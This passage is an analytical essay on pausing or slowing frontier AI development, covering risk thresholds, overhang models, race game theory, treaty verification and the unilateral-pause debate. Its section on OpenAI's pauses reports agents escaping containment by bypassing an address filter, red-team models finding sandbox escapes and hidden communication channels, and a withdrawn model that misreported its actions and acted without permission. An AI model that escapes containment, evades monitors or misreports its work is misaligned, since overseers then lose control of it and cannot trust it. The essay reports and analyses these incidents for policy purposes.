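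Irving's 50% estimate is the weaker part of his argument, because open debates don't by themselves make the odds even. He says that survival depends on what AI can do, what it is motivated to do, and how people act. If catastrophe required things to go wrong on all three, and each were an independent coin flip, the probability of catastrophe would be 12.5%. The three are not independent, since a more capable AI is also harder for people to stop, and there may be several routes to disaster, so the probability could be higher. Still, a 50% estimate needs arguments about each step, and a reader who rejects those arguments has no reason to accept it.

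His claim that the disputes will outlast the time for action is much better supported. The participants in the 2024 study ended about as far apart as they began. Evidence since then has changed people's views of AI's abilities far more than it has brought them closer to agreement about the danger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even an expert everyone trusted could not give a firm answer.

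We can use the estimates without settling who is right by asking only whether the probability of catastrophe is above the level at which a particular measure is worth taking. That level is lower for an effective step with few drawbacks than for a drastic one. Henry (2026) reports in *Whatever the Odds* that Christiano reasoned this way at the end of a lecture, saying that we need to prepare whether the probability is 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry adds that the odds should affect how much we spend but not which direction we take. This holds for the research into AI's inner workings that Henry has in mind, which is useful at almost any level of risk. It does not hold for every slowdown, because a drastic one can be right if the probability of catastrophe is 20% and wrong if it is 0.1%.

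Suppose a particular slowdown is worth it if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. Then a layperson does not need to know whether Irving's 50% or Nanda's 10% is the better estimate, since both are well above 1%. He also does not need to choose between the two averages in the earlier example, 10% and 1.6%, because both are above 1%. He would have to choose between them if the threshold were 5%.

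He can also ask how confident he would have to be in the sceptics to reject the measure. The risk is 20% if the concerned experts are right and 0.1% if the sceptics are right. His own probability falls below 1% only if he gives the concerned experts less than about a 4.5% chance of being right, so he has to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics are right in a dispute he cannot judge. With the line at 5%, being about 75% sure would be enough.

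## Whether extra time would lower the risk

A threshold for the total risk, such as 1% or 5%, assumes something about how well the slowdown works. Suppose a delay is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. The total risk then has to be at least 2% if the delay would remove half of it, and at least 10% if the delay would remove only a tenth. So the argument needs an estimate of the risk reduction, meaning how many percentage points a given slowdown would lower the probability of catastrophe by.

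The case for a pause depends on how much it would lower the risk. People often overlook this and treat a 20% chance that AI kills everyone as proof that a pause is justified. If the risk is 20% with or without a pause, the pause only causes delay. A slowdown that cuts the risk from 3% to 0.5% has a stronger case than one that cuts it from 20% to 19%.

A slowdown can reduce risk by less when the danger is greater. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that AI is safe at full pace, a 10% chance of a catastrophe that two more years of work would prevent, and a 10% chance of one that two years would not prevent. Her total risk is 20%, and a two-year slowdown lowers it by ten points. Then bad news about alignment changes her three figures to 60%, 5% and 35%. Her total risk has doubled to 40%, but the two-year slowdown now lowers it by only five points. She should care less about that slowdown than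 before, and more about a much longer one.

Amodei thinks a year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project replies that making the risk very small would take many years. He does not expect researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even if AI speeds up the research. This is partly why he wants a longer slowdown. Mowshowitz also doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough, though he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

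Announced delays also gain less time than they seem to. Anthropic is putting off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, but its researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research has a larger effect. If the company kept it up, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but a six-week delay in training probably adds far less than six weeks of safety work.

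### What people would do with the time

According to The Indian Express, Amodei would spend the extra time on "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. He also wants the public to have more time to deliberate about how society uses AI. OpenAI's troubles since July are a reason to spend time on security too, meaning the barriers that keep a model out of systems it should not access.

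Researchers studying why models deceive people need a model that does so. Testers need weeks with a finished model before the next one replaces it, and a slower release cycle would give them that directly. Security engineers can often fix a known weakness in days. Legislators and voters mainly need time, and stronger models don't help them much.

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 is therefore right about alignment but weaker about the rest. If every laboratory had stopped for six months after GPT-4 and then carried on as before, researchers would have had six more months with GPT-4 but no extra time with the agents of 2026. Governments, however, would have had six more months to write rules and train inspectors before those agents arrived. They might well have wasted that time, since people disagreed about what the rules should cover. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls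 for slower AI race* notes that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics thought the 2023 letter ignored present misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats.

Extra time helps alignment research most when models already show the faults that researchers need to study but are still too weak to do great harm. Amodei thinks we have reached that point. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI seems to agree that the work is overdue. Robin Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

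### Pausing now, later or at human level

Many people who expect to need a pause would rather save it for later, when they expect better AI to help with safety research. They also think pausing will be politically possible for only a limited number of months, which we should not use up early, and that pausing before anyone can see a danger would discredit the idea.

Katja Grace disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible. She argues that stopping takes a while, and that companies would keep building more dangerous models in the meantime. She also thinks a first pause would make a second much easier, because the mechanisms would already exist and people would know a pause could work. In her view, the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would push harder after seeing institutions control it. She also argues that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, so waiting until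 we are sure means starting late.

Her point about practice is open to doubt. Governments had a lot of practice with pandemic measures in 2020, and many people became more hostile to them. An AI pause would disrupt daily life far less, since everyone would keep the models they already use, so the comparison probably exaggerates the backlash. But a pause that ended without a visible benefit could still make the next one harder to win support for. Nobody has yet tried an international AI pause, so there is no record to settle this.

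Others would continue until AI reaches roughly human level and pause there. They think AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before that point, and that human-level AI would help greatly with safety research. It might, but stopping then looks harder than stopping now. Human-level AI would be worth enormous sums, so companies and their lobbyists would resist a pause more than ever. An AI that can do safety research can also do capabilities research, probably better, because capability gains are easier to measure. Secret projects would be harder to catch if one person with a copy of the model could do the work of a team of experts. A company that had planned to stop would also face a certain loss of profit to avoid a disaster that might not happen, so it would be under great pressure to convince itself that the disaster was unlikely.

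Supporters can answer that AI will by then have taken many people's jobs, and that angry voters will make a pause possible. That might happen, but possibly too late.

### Overhang

Overhang is computing power or ideas that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Suppose every developer stops training stronger models for a year. Chip factories keep running, and if the developers' computing power doubles every six months, the developers have four times as much by the end of the year. Their researchers have also thought of better methods but could not try them at full scale. The first training run after the pause uses all of this, so the new model is a big step up from the last one. Later models also follow more quickly. The pause has then delayed superintelligence by less than a year, and people have less time to examine each model along the way.

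*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) works out when this would make a pause backfire. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 75% is far above the typical answer in surveys of AI researchers.

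The laboratory in the model uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capabilities research and 5% for safety research. The total doubles every six months whatever the rules are, and quadrupling the computing power for capabilities research doubles its speed. Gan takes a distinction between two kinds of danger from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month the model is there. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. It depends on how far capability advances and not on how fast. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that shrinks both:

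hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.386.

Now suppose the laboratory stops for 12 months at the start, learns nothing, and its computing power does not grow. It then follows the same path it would have followed without the pause, with the same step hazard. But it has spent 12 extra months with its first model, at a hazard of 0.00235 a month, which adds about 0.028 to H and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 75.7%.

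If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the result reverses. The laboratory restarts with four times as much, so its research goes twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability without the pause, and it is still about a third faster at the end of the period. The laboratory therefore spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201, far more than the 0.028 that waiting adds. The probability of catastrophe falls to about 70.3%. So in this model overhang makes even a useless pause slightly beneficial, whereas people usually fear the opposite. The faster research also means that the 12-month pause delays the end of the period by only about five months.

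If a pause starts later, the laboratory waits with a more dangerous model, while the reduction in risk afterwards hardly changes. The two effects balance for a pause that starts 12.8 months after fully automated software engineering arrives. After that point, a pause in which no one learns anything raises the risk. We can't yet give that point a calendar date because we don't know when fully automated software engineering will arrive.

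Gan's result depends heavily on step hazard being proportional to speed. If progress at twice the speed is more than twice as dangerous per month, perhaps because testers miss faults they would otherwise have caught, then catching up after a pause could add more risk than the pause removed. This is the usual worry about overhang, and Gan acknowledges that his result does not cover it. He also counts no danger after the end of the period, which favours getting there quickly. He assumes computing power grows as fast during a pause as before it, though investors might build fewer data centres if nobody could use them to train stronger models. He leaves out rivals and assumes the laboratory always obeys the rules.

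Slowing down without learning anything does worse than pausing, because the laboratory spends longer with every model, including the most dangerous ones. Gan tests cutting capabilities research to 7.7% of computing power, which stretches the period from 18 months to 30. He also tests a rule that limits researchers to models from 21 months earlier, a far longer version of Amodei's waiting period. This rule is the most harmful in the table, because it adds time near the end, when models are most dangerous.

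| What the laboratory does | Does it learn anything about safety? | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Goes at full speed | Usual safety research | 75% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start, with computing power standing still | No | 75.7% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start, while computing power grows | No | 70.3% |
| Cuts capabilities research to 7.7% | No | 80.4% |
| Does research with models from 21 months earlier | No | 91.8% |
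| Pauses for 12 months at the start, moves that research effort to safety, then develops at the original pace | Yes | 15% |

Learning makes far more difference than overhang. In the last row, the pause lowers the risk by 60 points, compared with less than five when nothing is learned. The value of an extra month of pause is the knowledge gained in it multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger of waiting. Early in the period, much of the danger lies ahead and waiting is fairly safe. With the usual amount of safety research, an extra month starts to do harm after 15.9 months.

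Gan also tried assumptions that favour saving the pause for later. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, starting at once is still best. If half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies to the last ones, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is negligible. With both assumptions together, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points, instead of 44.8 if it starts at once. That gain of about three points is small compared with the danger of starting too late. But Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can already fully automate software engineering, so he did not test the earlier pause that Grace wants.

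All the results with learning depend on Gan's assumption that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project judged that outside assessors and a government cap on risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that policy as a 12-month pause and derived the 8.3% from that estimate. The model cannot be evidence that time would lower the risk, because Gan assumed this at the start.

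Whether a delay lowers the risk enough depends on how productive safety research is. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk at about 1.6% per company per month and delay AI by no more than a year. The laboratory then has 30 months to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety research. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is half as productive, it takes more than 34 months, so no rule can meet both limits.

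### OpenAI's two pauses

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

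OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and to watch its models more closely. Its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, so the company extended it to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July break-in. Staff should now get an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and should stop the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. Part of it relies on the model's written reasoning, which is not always an accurate guide to a model's aims, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom called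 the company's effort legitimate.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports another escape five weeks after that announcement. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter that blocked outside addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences again. It also decided not to resume training that model, although the training had correctly penalised what it did.

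The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, according to OpenAI's account quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company had teams of its best hacking models attack its own systems. The models found no easy way to reach the internet without the monitors detecting it, but they did find previously unknown flaws, escapes from the virtual machines meant to contain agents, and a hidden way for agents to communicate through the hardware. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few connections open for services like logging and authentication, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

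OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will reconsider when its safeguards improve enough, but it has not said what that would take. OpenAI has also built a central control system that can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

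The pauses show that a leading company can stop its most advanced training, find serious faults and start again within weeks. They also lend some support to Grace's point about practice, since the second pause was broader than the first and OpenAI came out of it with a faster way to stop. But the August pause might have looked like a success if nobody had checked again in September, and nobody knows how many of the repairs OpenAI would have made without pausing.

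OpenAI mostly fixed containment and monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on containment during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. Better containment could prevent some disasters, but it doesn't stop a model from trying to escape. Around the end of the September pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not one of the paused models. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that in tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Testing caught these faults, but after the two pauses OpenAI still had not learned how to prevent them.

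Such short pauses also provide almost no evidence about overhang. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by about 4% in 11 days. Both times, OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough, so these cases don't show how a pause would end if the company could not make that decision.

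## Whether a slowdown could be kept up against rivals

OpenAI's pauses were too short for a rival to gain much from them, but a much longer one could put a less careful competitor in the lead. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), a guide to an early debate about pausing, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten noted that the companies most likely to obey a pause are those that care most about safety. A pause therefore mainly hurts those companies unless somebody can enforce it on the rest.

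The leading companies say their caution depends on their rivals. Anthropic promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, but it loosened the promise early in 2026 and will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too. He answered "I think so", then warned that coordination is hard, according to Shapira's *Special Report*.

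### How a pause by the careful can raise the risk

If only careful developers slow down, the "slow down" row of the argument's table can also contain a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 8% if a careful developer builds superintelligence first and 12% if a careless one does. If everyone races and the two kinds of developer are equally likely to be first, the risk is 10%. If everyone pauses, it falls to 5%. If only the careful developers pause and they never catch up, a careless one gets there first and the risk is 12%.

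The careful developers now have to decide whether to pause first and hope that the others follow. If the chance that the others follow is p, the risk after pausing first is 5p + 12(1 − p), or 12 − 7p. This is below 10 only if p is more than 2/7, about 29%. In general, the chance has to exceed

(risk if only the careful pause − risk if all race) / (risk if only the careful pause − risk if all pause)

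The answer changes a lot with the inputs.

| Assumption | All race | All pause | Only the careful pause | Chance of being followed must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| Careful developers are barely safer than the others | 10% | 5% | 10.5% | 9% |
| Careful developers are much safer than the others | 10% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| A pause by everyone achieves little | 10% | 9% | 12% | 67% |
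| A pause by everyone achieves a lot | 10% | 1% | 12% | 18% |
| Careless developers relax once nobody is chasing them | 10% | 5% | 9% | 0% |

In the last row, the careful developers should pause even if they are certain that nobody will follow. That case might occur, because companies cut corners partly out of fear of one another, though people who make the race objection usually assume it can't.

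The calculation also assumes that nobody will agree to a pause unless the careful companies pause first. If there is a 20% chance of a general agreement even while they keep racing, the risk of carrying on is 9% instead of 10%, and pausing first lowers the risk only if the chance that others follow exceeds 3/7, about 43%. So a company should ask how much more likely the others are to stop if it stops first, not only whether they would follow.

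These objections don't apply to a pause that binds everyone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Alexander, 2026) mocks opponents who answer every proposal for a joint US-China pause by saying that China would race ahead while the US paused. Alexander is right that this doesn't answer the proposal, since China would be pausing too. For a mutual pause, the figures to compare are 10% and 5%, and the serious doubts are whether rivals would sign and whether they would cheat.

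### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Many people assume that no state would sign an agreement to slow down, because each is better off racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with game theory. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the mathematics.

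In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets 0 if W is 1. A catastrophe gives both states −C, whoever caused it. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner was racing and zero if it was pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is. In the main case, a racing state beats an equally capable pausing one about 82% of the time.

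Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and C is 3. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses gets 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
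| **This state races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does better by doing what the other does, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Which one occurs depends on how much the states trust each other to pause. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 48% likely to do so.

According to the paper's formulas, two equal states are in this position when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each races whatever the other does, as the pessimists expect. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If losing is worth 0, a C of 1.6 means catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. So the pessimists' view holds only if leaders think human extinction is hardly worse than coming second, which would be strange. Few leaders would say this, but many may act as if they believed it because they doubt the catastrophe will happen.

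A smaller prize makes cooperation easier. If the prize, W, is 0.7 instead of 1, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect.

When one state is well ahead, the state behind is the obstacle to a slowdown. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader would then pause alone once C was above about 1.4, but its rival would race to overtake it until C reached about 3.6. Above that, the leader's pause is enough to make pausing the rival's best choice.

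The model, however, leaves out the danger behind the race objection, which is that a rival would build something more dangerous. It gives both states the same 15% risk when they race, so a pause by one state lowers the total risk from 15% to about 12%. States in the model race because they fear losing. A state that "pauses" can also still win, so the pause is closer to very careful development. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they model a single decision by two players, and expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to keep.

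They also argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, polls, summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The polls mostly show that people think catastrophe is a real possibility, which doesn't establish that governments now consider it far worse than losing to a rival.

### What a treaty would limit, and who would check

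Trust is easier when each side can see what the other is doing. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop superintelligence, published a draft treaty that is mostly about making this possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

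The treaty measures a training run by the total number of calculations it takes. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone could do smaller runs freely. The ban would cover a run as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. Each year, better methods let developers get more from the same computing power, so the treaty would also restrict research into those methods.

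Inspectors would mainly track AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and the coalition would track new ones as they left the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether each chip was running an existing model or training a new one.

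Sixteen H100s, each doing about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would take about two years to reach the treaty's upper limit. But 1,600 of them, costing perhaps $50 million, would take about a week. Any government could afford that, so inspectors would have to find hidden clusters of a thousand chips as well as giant data centres. One such breach would probably not be a disaster, because the resulting model would be no larger than those of 2025. A breach would be more worrying if the cheats also had much better training methods, which are far harder to track than chips.

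Training models well beyond today's best would be harder to hide. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group estimate that it would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, and that anyone cheating would have to convince the world they were doing something else. They propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, so a few governments could control production. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more. Its weak point is existing chips, which could still train models until governments retired them.

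Anthropic is less confident that cheating could be detected. When it called in June for a way to pause collectively, it conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to continue quietly would be enormous. Military projects would be the hardest to check, because governments have ordinary reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of military sites, so a refusal wouldn't prove cheating. Scher and colleagues would let the US and China rely on their own intelligence gathering as well as shared inspections, but they admit that verification could leak secrets.

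If a country cheated or refused to join, the coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort would disrupt the country's AI project. Disruption could mean sabotage or something worse, and against a nuclear power it could start a war. Anyone who counts the benefits of an enforced pause should also count this risk of a catastrophe not caused by AI.

The treaty would also require governments to give officials the power to monitor what AI researchers were working on and forbid it, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. They may be right, since whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than the officials enforcing the treaty. But this defence is less convincing to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, and they would live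 under the restrictions too.

They judged in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. AI now does much more of the work of improving AI, so limits on chips probably slow AI progress less than they would have a year ago.

### The dispute over stopping alone

No such treaty exists, and in the autumn of 2026 people who fear AI argued bitterly about what careful companies should do without one. Alexander started the argument with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that careful companies must stop even if their rivals don't, that worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others keep racing. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* quotes this definition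 and explains Alexander's reasoning.

Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it will probably not happen, so the careful companies also need a fallback, Plan C. They would build as large a lead as possible, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and use the lead to make one AI safe. They would then release it just before their rivals caught up. Plan C would lack the lead and the people it needs if those companies had already stopped and their most worried employees had quit.

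This depends on how much a short lead can achieve. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, but thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Lifland, who expects the work to take many years, would presumably agree. If they are right, a careful company's superintelligence would be almost as dangerous as a careless one's. The second row of the table of thresholds covers this case, in which a lone pause needs only a 9% chance that others will follow.

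The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety is expensive, and that companies can afford it only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views. His economic point is sound, but a lead improves safety only if the company eventually uses it to slow down. Decker wants to keep the lead for now because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. He also thinks nobody will ever know that alignment is solved, which would make it hard to say when using the lead had been worthwhile.

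Geoffrey Irving, who wants a pause now, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training, decides for itself exactly what the pause covers, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If no others pause in response, it resumes training, which limits the damage. Suppose the company restarts with a smaller lead and the risk ends up at 10.5% instead of 12%. The chance that others follow then has to exceed only 0.5/5.5, again about 9%.

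Rivals might wait for the pause to end, and the company would have to choose how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause. On that estimate, a three-month trial would use up half the US lead if other US companies paused too. If they kept going, the pausing company would lose ground to them first.

Alexander would prefer companies to promise to pause if others do. Irving answers that this is not necessarily easier than just pausing, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to his own plan, in which a company pauses first and must later decide whether enough rivals have followed.

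The most important number is the probability that rivals would follow, and there is little evidence about it. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's claim that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. But copying a popular practice is much easier than giving up months of progress. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is a small test of Irving's idea. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following. OpenAI's leaders gave a friendly reply within hours, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but this is not the same as delaying a training run.

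Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should pursue a global pause while preparing for failure, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees about what would happen if one more person resigned or one more company stopped. He argues that even if it would be a disaster for every careful person to leave, one more public resignation may help both plans by drawing attention to the danger. Coxon's resignation in September did draw attention. Mowshowitz also rejects the excuse that somebody else would build dangerous AI anyway, and says that anyone helping to build it needs a very good reason.

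In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the form of Alexander's reasoning. He says people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Plan C fails this test because any company or country can consider itself the careful one. A Chinese developer that trusts itself more than it trusts Anthropic has the same reason to accelerate, so if everyone followed Plan C, everyone would race. The example with careful and careless developers hides this problem because it assumes that everybody knows which are which.

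*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he wants a mutual pause first, but that when bargaining fails, the better side does not have to surrender. Alexander does not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with his own analogies. In one, a drug cartel is arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

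Alexander's comparison with Ukraine works only if the careful company's product is much safer than its rival's. If Ukraine wins, there is no risk that its own weapons will kill everyone in the country. A superintelligence that its developers cannot align might kill everyone whichever company builds it, and in that case Pace's analogy fits better. Buterin's objection matters even if careful companies are safer, because other companies may not believe that they are.

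### Where governments stand

A government can make careless companies slow down along with careful ones, so a law could end the race within one country. A law could also remove a legal obstacle to voluntary agreements. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts might treat an agreement between rival AI companies to slow down as an illegal restriction on output or innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so the companies would need the government's help even if they all wanted to slow down.

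In September 2026 the two most important governments, those of the US and China, both rejected a slowdown. Two days after Amodei published his first pacing essay, Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". European governments said halting AI was not an option, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would cost the US its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) cites Johnson's position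 as evidence that both sides of the American debate want to contain China.

China's complaint is self-serving, but it has some basis. Amodei wants China to join a global slowdown while the US restricts China's access to advanced chips, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the weaker state already needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause. Trump's attitude also makes agreement harder. According to TechRadar, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", which amounts to assuming that W equals 1.

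The two governments have since begun to talk. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. This is a real change from September, but neither statement commits anyone to slow down.

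In Congress, the most relevant proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described all three on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of them is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it this month.

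A US law alone would leave China free to race. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk through their company Gladstone AI, do not expect a treaty to fix this, because the Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they say a deal is more likely to follow a disaster. Their example is an AI incident that cuts power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. Trump and Xi might then agree to stop within days, but Jeremie Harris says the technology to check confidently that China had stopped does not exist yet. Governments could start developing it now without waiting for a pause.

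## What an unnecessary delay would cost

If governments managed to enforce a slowdown, it would bind everyone whether or not AI was dangerous. The asymmetric-stakes argument depends on a needless delay doing little harm, and critics often respond by counting the deaths that would occur during the delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it.

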